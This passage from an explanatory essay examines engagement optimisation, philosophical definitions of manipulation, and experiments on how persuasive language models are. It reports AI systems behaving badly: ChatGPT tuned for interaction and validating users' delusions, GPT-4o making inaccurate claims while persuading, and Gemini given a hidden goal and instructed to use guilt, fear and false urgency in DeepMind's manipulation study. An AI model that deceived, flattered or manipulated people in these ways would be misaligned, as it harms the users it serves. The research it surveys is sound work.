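Researchers can also leave people on the platforms and change what they see. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Five alternative algorithms promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news, and a control group kept the normal ranking. Across the five algorithms, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Hostility between supporters of different parties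 fell slightly, well-being did not change detectably, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

Stray and colleagues conclude that a change meant to benefit society need not reduce engagement on a platform. But users may not enjoy a feed that someone else considers good for them. Two of the algorithms, which added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, accounted for most of the decline in users' experiences.

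### The case for engagement

People need to use a health programme enough to benefit from it, but it doesn't follow that they should use it as much as possible. Most people assigned to ChatMind never finished its therapy sessions, and a reminder that brought some of them back might have helped them. By contrast, Bloom's conversational coach kept people in the app for much longer, with no sign that they walked more.

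Many heavy users are happy with their use. About 42 percent of the participants in the *Digital addiction* experiment did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, and most felt that their phones made their lives better. People can also overuse social media and still get a large overall benefit from it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms give them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

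Those benefits may look smaller once effects on other people are included. The economists cite work by Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that social media's value to its users turned negative after counting the harm to people who stay off it. Someone may wish that a platform didn't exist and still use it every day because all her friends are there. Her use then shows only that she would find being left out worse.

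Polls give some support to both sides. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 percent, while the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44 to 38 percent. The algorithm may serve heavy users well, or people who dislike it may have cut back their use.

In September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, argued against an Australian proposal to make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports his warning that engagement can fall by as much as half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction also drops sharply, because companies and publishers fill the feed. Constantin replies that the lawmakers regard time on the platform as the harm, so Mosseri is objecting to the result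 they want. That is a fair answer on engagement, but the drop in satisfaction would be a real loss to users. She answers this point better by arguing that businesses post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. If so, a chronological feed might improve after they lost that reward.

Researchers also dispute whether "addiction" is the right word for heavy use. Economists use it for a combination of habit and poor self-control, which they can measure. Psychiatrists apply stricter criteria, and the standard American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) found that some software engineers had trouble reducing their use of language models or felt upset without them, but their accounts of their work rarely suggested a loss of control or serious disruption.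 Most used the models heavily to get things done.

Other researchers think the word "addiction" fits some chatbot users. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes compulsive role-play, attachment to simulated companions and endless pursuit of information, but warns against treating everyday behaviour as an illness. For a designer, the diagnosis matters less than whether people would choose in advance to use the chatbot this way. The office worker can have no disorder and still lose an hour a day that she wanted for something else.

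### What a product could optimise instead

The most obvious alternative is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues used the ratings from their Twitter study to build a hypothetical feed for each person from the ten posts that person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it left out posts from the other political side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People may sincerely want to see more of their own side, so a feed based on stated preferences can satisfy them and still leave them worse informed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, the feed avoided much of this problem. They had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, far fewer than a real platform would have.

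Results also depend on how the software collects people's preferences. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48 percent of the time and the baseline feed 29 percent of the time. A feed based on a structured manual method of stating preferences did hardly better than the baseline (33 against 28 percent). Interviews take time, and the answers go out of date. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), which had young adults design news feeds for imaginary people, treats stated preferences as a complement to engagement, not a replacement.

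A company could instead ask people afterwards whether their time was well spent. Their answers would be closer to endorsed preferences, because the impulse has passed and they know what they got. But the answers arrive late, and many people won't give them, particularly those who have left in disgust. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of extra data could help a platform learn which kinds of content people consume on impulse and which they value on reflection. A few thousand answers might then guide the ranking for millions of people.

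*Before You Scroll Again* tries to predict regret from data about the user's situation and readings from wearable sensors. A phone could use such a prediction to suggest a break. But a company that wants the office worker to keep going could also use a system that predicts when she will find it hardest to stop.

The third possibility is to measure progress towards the user's own goal. This suits a walking coach, which can count steps, and it would stop the coach in the earlier example from favouring whichever message got the user to open the app. It suits a music service less well, since most people who open one only want to hear some music. Goals are also proxies for benefit, and people change their minds about them.

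For a feed, the goal could be a time limit the user sets herself. The limit does little if she can cancel it instantly, but she may abandon the tool if she can never cancel it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested limits that people could extend only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. They argue that if temptation passes quickly, even a short wait lets people decide more calmly. They also suggest that governments could require apps to prompt users to set limits, or to set a default limit that users can change. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) argues for changing the interface itself, which appears to give people a greater sense of control than separate tools for limiting use.

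The economists offer a useful test for individual features. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if they would choose to keep it. A company could ask its users each evening whether they want autoplay on the next day. It would have to accept the answer even if viewing fell, so a company that sells advertising has a reason not to ask.

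AI companies differ on how much time spent matters. Constantin reports that Meta has presented it as a success that its AI gets people to spend more time on Instagram. OpenAI plays down time spent as a measure of success and argues that its interests match its users' because people who get real help will keep subscribing. In August 2025, it added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. Subscriptions remove the need to sell advertisers more minutes, but people can keep paying out of habit, just as they can keep scrolling, so renewals share some of the weaknesses of session length as a measure of benefit.

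There is also evidence that OpenAI's practice differed from its stated aims. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that the company had optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction. To judge whether the stated aims or the investigation's findings better describe ChatGPT today, outsiders would need to know which measurements can lead OpenAI to withhold an update, and whether it has ever rejected an update that increased use but that people valued less.

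## What makes influence manipulative

A company can get people to use a product more than is good for them without manipulating them, because the product may just be hard to put down. When people call an influence manipulative, they usually mean that it is wrong because of how it affects a person's decision, regardless of the outcome. Philosophers have been trying since the 1970s to specify which ways of influencing a decision are manipulative. They agree about many examples but still disagree about the definition. Software makes the problem harder because most of these philosophers had in mind a person who manipulates others deliberately.

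### Five ways to get someone to walk

The walking coach could influence the office worker in at least five ways:

| Kind of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives her reasons that she can weigh | The app explains what regular walking does for blood pressure and links to the research |
| Nudging | Changes how choices appear and leaves them all open | The app puts a lunchtime walk in her calendar, and she can delete it |
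| Deception | Intentionally causes a false belief | The app tells her that everyone else in her group has reached the target, when the group has only one other member |
| Coercion | Uses a threat to leave her one reasonable option | Her employer, which runs the programme, threatens to dismiss anyone who averages under 8,000 steps |
| Manipulation | Definitions differ | The app holds back friendly messages from colleagues all morning so that she feels left out, then suggests a group walk |

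The message about her group deceives her even though it is true. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reserves the word "lie" for statements the speaker doesn't believe, and points out that people can also deceive with true statements. He adds that coercion is usually open, because a threat works only on someone who knows about it.

The held-back messages are an easy case because the app hides what it is doing, exploits a weakness and makes her feel lonely when she has no reason to. Philosophers disagree about which of these features makes it manipulation.

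### Four definitions and their problems

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally targets a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and the target isn't aware of this and couldn't easily find out. The weakness may be a bias that nearly everyone shares or something particular to the target, such as money trouble. They think information technology suits this kind of influence because it collects data about people's weaknesses and adapts to them, and because people stop noticing devices they use every day.

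One objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that some manipulation is easy to see. In Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation*, a marketing expert called Zaire starts getting advertisements for baby products as she approaches her thirtieth birthday. She never planned to have children and knows exactly how the targeting works, but she begins to doubt her decision anyway. Guilt trips are often just as obvious. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide an influence, and that people can allow for an influence once they know about it. This describes a clumsy salesman well, but it fits Zaire badly, because she understood the advertisements from the start and they still made her doubt her decision. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a victim who notices it was never manipulated. Governments might then educate the public and leave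 the manipulators alone.

Robert Noggle's definition is closer to trickery. In 1996 he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those standards. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The definition covers open guilt trips if the guilt is excessive. Noggle also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), which describes his own work among others'.

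This theory does not obviously cover nagging. If the coach buzzes every five minutes until the office worker gets up, she believes nothing false, and her irritation is appropriate. Noggle's newer theory, the mistake account, is meant to include such cases. He argues that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, and that this is a mistake just as a false belief is. On this account, if she thinks she should finish her report and gets up only because she can't stand the buzzing, she has made a mistake. But if the buzzing is bad enough, a five-minute walk may be a sensible way to stop it, and then getting up is not a mistake. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure works through akrasia.

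*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) defines an influence as manipulative when it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's ability to reflect and deliberate before choosing. This seems too broad. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet appeals to fear and may tell smokers nothing new, and a job applicant who wears a suit isn't giving the interviewer a reason to hire him, yet few people would call either manipulative.

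Sunstein could answer that "sufficiently" allows for this, since a smoker has plenty of time to think about the photograph. He also holds that a manipulative act can be good, so calling an act manipulative doesn't settle whether it was wrong. The first answer requires us to know how much reflection each decision deserves. A request to share medical records deserves a good deal of thought, while a reminder to stand up deserves hardly any. Klenk complains that Sunstein's definition relies on an unstated theory of appropriate influence.

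Klenk defines manipulation as influence by someone who wants a person to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons for it to her. He first called this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* changes the word to "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. The manipulator may care a great deal about the person, and even about whether she has good reasons. On this view, a designer who sincerely wants the office worker to be healthy still manipulates her if he would have used the same message even if it gave her no insight into why she should walk. Klenk considers notifications in the meditation app Headspace manipulative if the company chose them to raise engagement no matter what, but not if it chose them to show people reasons to meditate.

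Klenk's test counts a great many shopkeepers, and the parents of small children, as manipulators. He accepts this because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral description and thinks it is often permissible. That answers the objection that the test is too broad, but it gives up the ordinary meaning of the word, and he then needs a separate theory of when indifference is wrong. The test has a practical advantage for investigators because it depends on how a company chose its methods, and companies keep records of that.

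### Nudges that learn

Whether a nudge is manipulative depends on the nudge and on the definition of manipulation. Susser and colleagues say nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they work openly and help people think. They suspect that putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is manipulative, because it relies on customers not noticing, though they add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified.

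Some nudging is unavoidable, since something on a shelf has to be at eye level. This is a common defence of nudging, but it doesn't excuse every nudge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train who can't help bumping into people. He spots a rival for the job he is about to be interviewed for, and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes.

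A fruit display stays where it is, but a digital walking coach can change its wording, timing and defaults for each person and revise them every night. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for nudges that use large amounts of data to adapt continuously and give each user a "highly personalised choice environment". Critics consider hypernudges worse than ordinary nudges.

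Personalised influence is harder to inspect. A journalist can photograph a cafeteria, and customers can complain to each other about it. But only the office worker who receives a personalised message sees it, and the software may have dropped it by the next day. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, report an argument by Willis that companies which target people this finely produce too many versions to monitor or reconstruct. The usual legal test, based on how a reasonable person would react to an advertisement, also stops working when the company aimed the advertisement at one person at one moment.

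A hypernudge can also exploit weaknesses that a fixed nudge can't. Defaults rely on inertia, which almost everyone has, but a system with enough data could find out that the office worker has been frightened about her health since her father's stroke. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could detect in real time when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or like a "failure". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

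It is less clear that hypernudges are more powerful. The trials so far have found little extra benefit from personalisation, and one person rarely supplies enough data to learn much. A large platform can instead learn from all its users. Suppose it has twenty wordings of a message, whose true effects average 1.4 percentage points with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the twenty will average about 3.3 points, and a platform that can try each wording on 100,000 people has a good chance of finding it or one nearly as good. The search doesn't distinguish a wording that works because it is clear from one that works because it scares people.

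Fixed nudges have faults too. A default target of 8,000 steps suits most people but hurts someone with a bad knee until she changes it. A system that learns could lower her target or stop sending messages she ignores. Personalisation and constant updating are therefore not wrong in themselves, but they make it harder for anyone outside the company to find out how a system affects people, whatever its objective.

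### Does disclosure help?

Defenders of nudging also argue that nudges can work when people know about them. If the app tells the office worker about a default and its purpose, and she keeps it, the default hasn't relied on her ignorance, which helps to answer the charge of hidden influence.

Disclosure may still not protect her, because knowing about inertia doesn't stop it from affecting people. Like Zaire, who knew about the advertisements, she may have been influenced by something she knew about. She may also have kept the default because she was happy with it.

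Susser and colleagues argue that a notice is not enough, because people need to know who is influencing them, how and why. A line in the settings about "personalising your experience" gives the office worker none of this. She would learn more from a message explaining that she often opens the app when it mentions her colleagues, and that the company earns money when she opens it. But she might get five of these messages a day, and would probably stop reading them.

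It matters whether the company discloses its tactics or its objective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and studies an interface that discloses manipulative tactics during a conversation. A walking coach could be open about its tactics and still hide its objective. The office worker can see her streak on the screen, but not that the company counts minutes.

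### Can a system manipulate without meaning to?

Suppose a designer sets the coach's software to increase app openings. Messages about being overtaken produce the most openings, so the algorithm sends more of them, and the office worker becomes anxious. Nobody at the company decided to make her anxious, and the algorithm has no concept of anxiety.

People can manipulate others without consciously planning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne argues that this is manipulative even though Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how they get them to do it.

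Carroll and colleagues break the problem into four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if changing her would increase its reward. The coach that counts minutes has one, because a message can make her anxious and anxiety can raise her minutes. But the coach that counts steps also has an incentive to change her motivation, and a maths tutor has one to change what a pupil believes. An incentive is therefore only a reason to look more closely. Incentives also depend on the period over which a system adds up its rewards. Software that maximises use over a year might gain from making someone dependent on it, but software that counts only the next half hour would not.

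For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require anything like a human mind. They cite four conditions from Ashton, who based them on criminal law. The system must have had alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action would cause that result, and benefit from it.

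The bandit algorithm described earlier, which chose between messages A and B, arguably meets all four conditions for app openings. It could have sent A, it records openings, it estimates that B will produce one 58 percent of the time, and openings are its reward. It does not meet them for the user's anxiety, which it neither observes nor predicts. So, in this thin sense, it intends her to open the app but does not intend the feeling that makes her do it. A language model that reasoned "she is lonely tonight, so mention her colleagues" would come much closer to a human manipulator.

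Intent also helps separate a pattern from an accident. A bandit sometimes tries a message just to learn its effect, and Carroll and colleagues are reluctant to call such a message manipulation when it does harm. One could check for a pattern by changing the circumstances. If messages about colleagues stopped working and the software switched to another way of getting her to open the app, the influence would be systematic.

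Their treatment of covertness is less convincing. They think manipulation probably has to be covert, because a person who knows about an influence has been persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. But suppose the coach shows a cartoon dog that whimpers whenever the office worker sits down. She may recognise the tactic, resent it and go for a walk anyway, without having been coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

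Harm is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate how people would have changed without the system, then decide whether the difference is bad. They can compare a walking coach with no coach, but for a news feed the alternative might be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed, and people with different politics will disagree about which changes are harmful.

The Stanford entry sets out several ways to answer whether algorithms can manipulate. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that algorithms manipulate, or say that they manipulate only in a looser sense. One could also follow Klenk and look for a lack of concern, in the system or its designer, with how the influence works. This last option seems the most useful because a company that trains software to increase the time people spend on it, and never checks how the software does so, is negligent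 even if it meant no harm. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

Klenk's view has the awkward consequence that HeartSteps, too, would count as manipulative. Its algorithm chooses messages by their effect on steps, and takes no more account of reasons than one that maximises minutes of use. Klenk doubted that machines could do this, since most couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. That doubt is less convincing now. A current language model can explain why a walk would help, and a developer can instruct it to choose messages with the aim of explaining this.

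### Manipulating people for their own good

Even if a coach's manipulation makes someone healthier, Susser and colleagues would object that it undermines autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions for reasons one recognises and endorses. Manipulation can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, or make them act for reasons that aren't theirs. Susser and colleagues imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight. He would be glad, but also confused and suspicious, because he would no longer understand his own behaviour.

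Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy rather than assume it does. A walking trial could test this by asking participants why they walk, telling them how the app chose its messages, and then asking whether they still want to use the app.

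Other philosophers object that a manipulator treats a person as a device. Claudia Mills writes that for a manipulator reasons are "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. A bandit algorithm similarly selects messages based on how well they have worked, regardless of whether they give people good reasons.

Most philosophers think that manipulation is usually wrong but that something more important can outweigh the wrong. The Stanford entry gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He has probably done the right thing, but it would have been better to find another way. A coach that helps people keep their resolutions is in a similar position, but much less is at stake and there are usually other ways to help.

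### Four hard cases

The definitions give different answers when an influence has some of the usual features of manipulation but not others. The table applies the definitions to four things the walking coach might do.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Trickery or mistake (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Indifference (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A streak she asked for | No | Only if it causes excessive guilt or dread | Probably not | Depends why the company offers it |
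| A true message timed to a lonely moment | Yes, if the reason for the timing is hidden | Unclear | Probably | Yes, if the company chose the time only because it works |
| A disclosed default | No | Not unless it misleads her or exploits akrasia | Borderline | Yes, if the company simply relies on inertia |
| A lie that makes her healthier | Yes | Yes | Deception, and perhaps not manipulation | Yes |

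The office worker knows that she hates to break a streak, so she switches on a streak counter to get herself out on wet days. She has chosen this pressure and understands it, but her consent has limits. In *Designing Social Actors*, Alberts (2024) imagines a morning of notifications in which a language app warns a user not to throw away 26 days of progress and another message tells her she has made the app's mascot cry. Alberts argues that how a system treats a person matters even when its aims are good. The office worker agreed to a counter, not to messages that make her feel guilty, and she should be able to switch the counter off on a day when she has flu.

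Suppose a coaching app infers that a user is alone on a Friday evening and tells her, truthfully, that three colleagues are out walking. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, which they condemn as manipulative: a psychiatrist's advertisements reach people with suspected depression at the times of day when they feel worst. But a lonely evening is also when the user has most reason to want company. If the app sends the message at that moment because a walk with colleagues would help her, the timing makes it easier for her to see a real reason to go. If it does so because lonely people stay in the app longer, it exploits her. The message and its timing are the same in both cases, so she couldn't tell which it was without knowing the app's objective.

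**The default.** The app enrols her in a weekly walking group and tells her so, with a button to leave and a note that most people never change this setting. Klenk would still ask whether the company chose the default to draw her attention to the group or because it expected her not to bother leaving. His definition departs furthest from ordinary usage here, since few people would feel manipulated by a setting explained so openly.

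The app tells the office worker that people her age average 9,500 steps, when the true figure is 6,000. She walks more and her blood pressure falls. This may not be manipulation on Sunstein's definition, because she can reflect carefully on a false number, but he thinks deception is also generally wrong, though not always. His mother once told his father that hospital tests had found nothing serious, when he had a brain tumour and about a year to live, and Sunstein writes that he doesn't know whether she was wrong. There is no such excuse for the app's lie, because the app could have given the office worker the true figure and a good reason to exceed it. If she discovers the lie, she will also have reason to doubt everything else the app tells her about her health.

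### What most accounts have in common

Some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, writes that the field still lacks a broad theory of manipulation. According to the Stanford entry, he proposes that cases of manipulation resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. On his view, an influence is more manipulative the more it operates a person like a mechanism. The factors he considers include whether it exploits her weaknesses, how transparent it is, whether she wants its effects, and how far it departs from what she would expect in the situation.

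Similar factors matter in most of the other accounts: whether the person can find out how the influence works and what it is for, whether it helps or impairs her judgement, and whether it makes use of a weakness. Her consent counts in favour of the influence, especially if she can withdraw that consent. A company's conduct counts against it if the company didn't care how its methods worked as long as they were effective.

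Philosophers still dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden, whether it requires intent, whether open pressure counts as manipulation, and whether manipulation is normally wrong. In a 2026 debate with Noggle in the Journal of Practical Ethics, Cohen argues that it is not typically bad, because so much of it smooths over awkwardness between people. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we can leave the definition open, identify the feature of an influence that people object to, and ask whether influence with that feature is acceptable.

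## Whether knowing a person makes persuasion stronger

A coach can take into account that the office worker has been frightened since her father's stroke when it chooses its arguments. Many people worry that this kind of personal knowledge will make AI far more persuasive. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, Lachman (2026) imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI system about her burnout and the financial stress of her divorce. When she asks whether to take extra shifts at a reduced rate, the software can use this information to choose an argument that is likely to work on her. Lachman also writes that personalised content is 65 percent more persuasive than messages from humans or from AI that does not personalise.

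To test whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive, researchers have to compare the same AI with and without that data. Comparing a chatbot with a human can't test this, because the chatbot may simply argue better. Few researchers have kept the AI the same and varied only what it knows about people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

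### Matching messages to traits

The theory behind the claim is called psychological targeting. Software infers someone's traits from data, and the sender picks a message to suit those traits. Matz and Kosinski (2019) write that Facebook likes, tweets or purchase records are enough to accurately estimate attributes such as political ideology and sexual orientation. The coach could invite the office worker on a group walk if her likes suggest that she is outgoing, and offer a reserved colleague a quiet route through the park.

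Targeting helps only if different messages work best for different people. Suppose the group-walk message gets 12 percent of outgoing people and 10 percent of reserved people to go out, and the quiet-route message gets 10 percent of outgoing people and 12 percent of reserved people to do so. If there are equal numbers of each, sending everyone the same message gets 11 percent to go out, whichever message is used. Matching every person correctly gets 12 percent. If the software guesses the trait correctly for 70 percent of people, matching gets 11.4 percent, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over sending everyone the same message. If both groups respond better to the group-walk message, sending it to everyone works best, and knowing the trait doesn't help.

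Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and their colleagues tested the theory in three field experiments with online advertisements, and concluded that advertisements worked better when they matched people's psychological profiles. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the design could not establish this. One reason was that Facebook's software selects who in an audience sees an advertisement, favouring people it predicts will respond, so those who saw a matching advertisement may have differed from those who saw a mismatched one. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, in *Reply to Eckles et al*, agreed that this can threaten field studies but thought it very unlikely to explain their pattern of results. Randomly assigning advertisements to individuals would have avoided the dispute.

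By then, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data, had made the idea notorious. Behavioral Scientist's *Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, an extract from a book by the psychologist Sander van der Linden, notes that the effects of such targeting on users were unclear for a long time.

Language models made it easy to write a different message for each person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and others had ChatGPT write messages to suit traits such as personality and political orientation, and found that these messages influenced people's attitudes and intentions. Other early results were weaker. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes one experiment in which using demographic and political data did not make GPT-4's messages significantly more persuasive,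 and another in which advertisements adapted to personality were slightly more persuasive than generic ones. In all these studies, people read a fixed text and could not reply.

### A debate with GPT-4

The same team then tested whether personal data makes an opponent more persuasive in live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

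The researchers compared each condition with debates between two people who had no data about each other:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | –16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal data | –15.7% | –42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81 percent rise in the odds means that if we pair a debate against GPT-4 with personal data and a debate against a person, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4 percent of the pairs where the two differed. It does not mean that GPT-4 was 81 percent more persuasive. Lachman's figure of 65 percent may be a misreading of the 64.4 percent figure.

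The table compares everything with human opponents, so it doesn't show whether the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The article originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it, but in September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The corrected odds were 48.7 percent higher with the data, with a plausible range from –2.9 to +127.6 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. By the same conversion as before, GPT-4 with data would be more persuasive in about 60 percent of unequal cases. The true figure could be anywhere from 49 to 69 percent, so the data may have helped a good deal or not at all.

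### A much larger experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect a small effect. Its three studies included 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

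The researchers supplied personal data in three ways. The simplest was to add a participant's initial opinion and her written reasons for it to the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations that included these details and others such as age, education and political party. Finally, they built a reward model, a second model that used the same data to predict which of 12 or 20 possible replies would persuade her most. On average, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method added more than 1 point in any study. A typical persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so the data accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

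Other changes to the AI made a bigger difference:

| What the researchers changed | Extra change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Gave the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Used ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.59 |
| Told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Let a reward model pick the replies of open-source models | 2.32 |
| Used a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 one | 3.50 |
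| Had GPT-4.5 hold a conversation instead of writing one message | 3.60 |

These figures come from different groups of participants and models, so small differences between them mean little. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ in their post-training, the training a company gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text.

Most of the techniques that increased persuasion seem to have done so by adding information to the conversation. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Telling a model to appeal to people's moral values, a technique from research on political persuasion, was less effective than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

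The extra information was often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because instructing a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the initial persuasive effect remained.

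### Why the findings differ

After the correction, the two experiments no longer contradict each other. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of the relevant conditions, and the plausible range for their estimate includes no effect. The estimate from Hackenburg and colleagues is far more precise, so it is the better guide to how much this kind of data adds.

The personalised debates may have had a larger effect because of their design. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for facts, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more. They also assigned participants a side to defend, and people tended to become more attached to that side in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data. The British participants instead discussed their own opinions, for nine minutes on average, with models that could present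 a lot of evidence.

The models without personal data also talked with people, so the small figure of 0.43 points measures only what the data added to what people revealed anyway. It doesn't mean that knowing about a person is nearly useless. If the office worker tells a chatbot that she can't walk at lunch because of meetings, it can answer that objection without any prior data on her. Some of the advantage of conversation over a single message may come from replying to the individual in this way.

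People may also feel that a chatbot knows them when it has no data about them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes Penn State research which found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when it gave them false information. S. Shyam Sundar, a co-author of the research, explains that a chatbot's answer seems tailored because it is so specific to the user's question.

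### From opinions to actions

These experiments measured opinions, not actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. People who learned more changed their opinions more, but how much they learned had little relation to whether they signed. Personal data could therefore affect behaviour more than it affects opinions, or not affect behaviour at all.

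*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI was more persuasive than a professional canvassing firm at raising real donations for charity. Like the main result of the GPT-4 debates, this compares AI with humans, so it doesn't show whether knowing a person makes persuasion stronger.

Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative tactics help a model persuade people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, which is close to some of the philosophers' definitions. Its nine studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a risky investment fund. The researchers told the model to use tactics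 such as guilt, fear and false urgency with one group. For the other, they gave it no such tactics and told it not to deceive. A third group read cards with one-sided information.

The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies on public policy when it was instructed to, and in 8.8 percent when it was not. The instructed and uninstructed versions usually had about the same effect on participants. Participants changed their beliefs less when the model appealed to fear or guilt. This is only a correlation, and the model may have turned to these appeals when people were resisting.

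The effects on behaviour depended on the subject. In the policy studies, people who talked to the AI were more willing to sign a petition than people who read the cards, but not detectably more willing to donate part of their bonus. In finance, those who talked to the AI were more willing to stake bonus money on their chosen investment. In health, where participants chose between two food supplements, the AI had no detectable effect on either kind of behaviour. Participants found the model repetitive on health, possibly because of its safety training. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a test on British investors is weak evidence about Indian patients. The studies did not examine personal data, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that future work study highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people.

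### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

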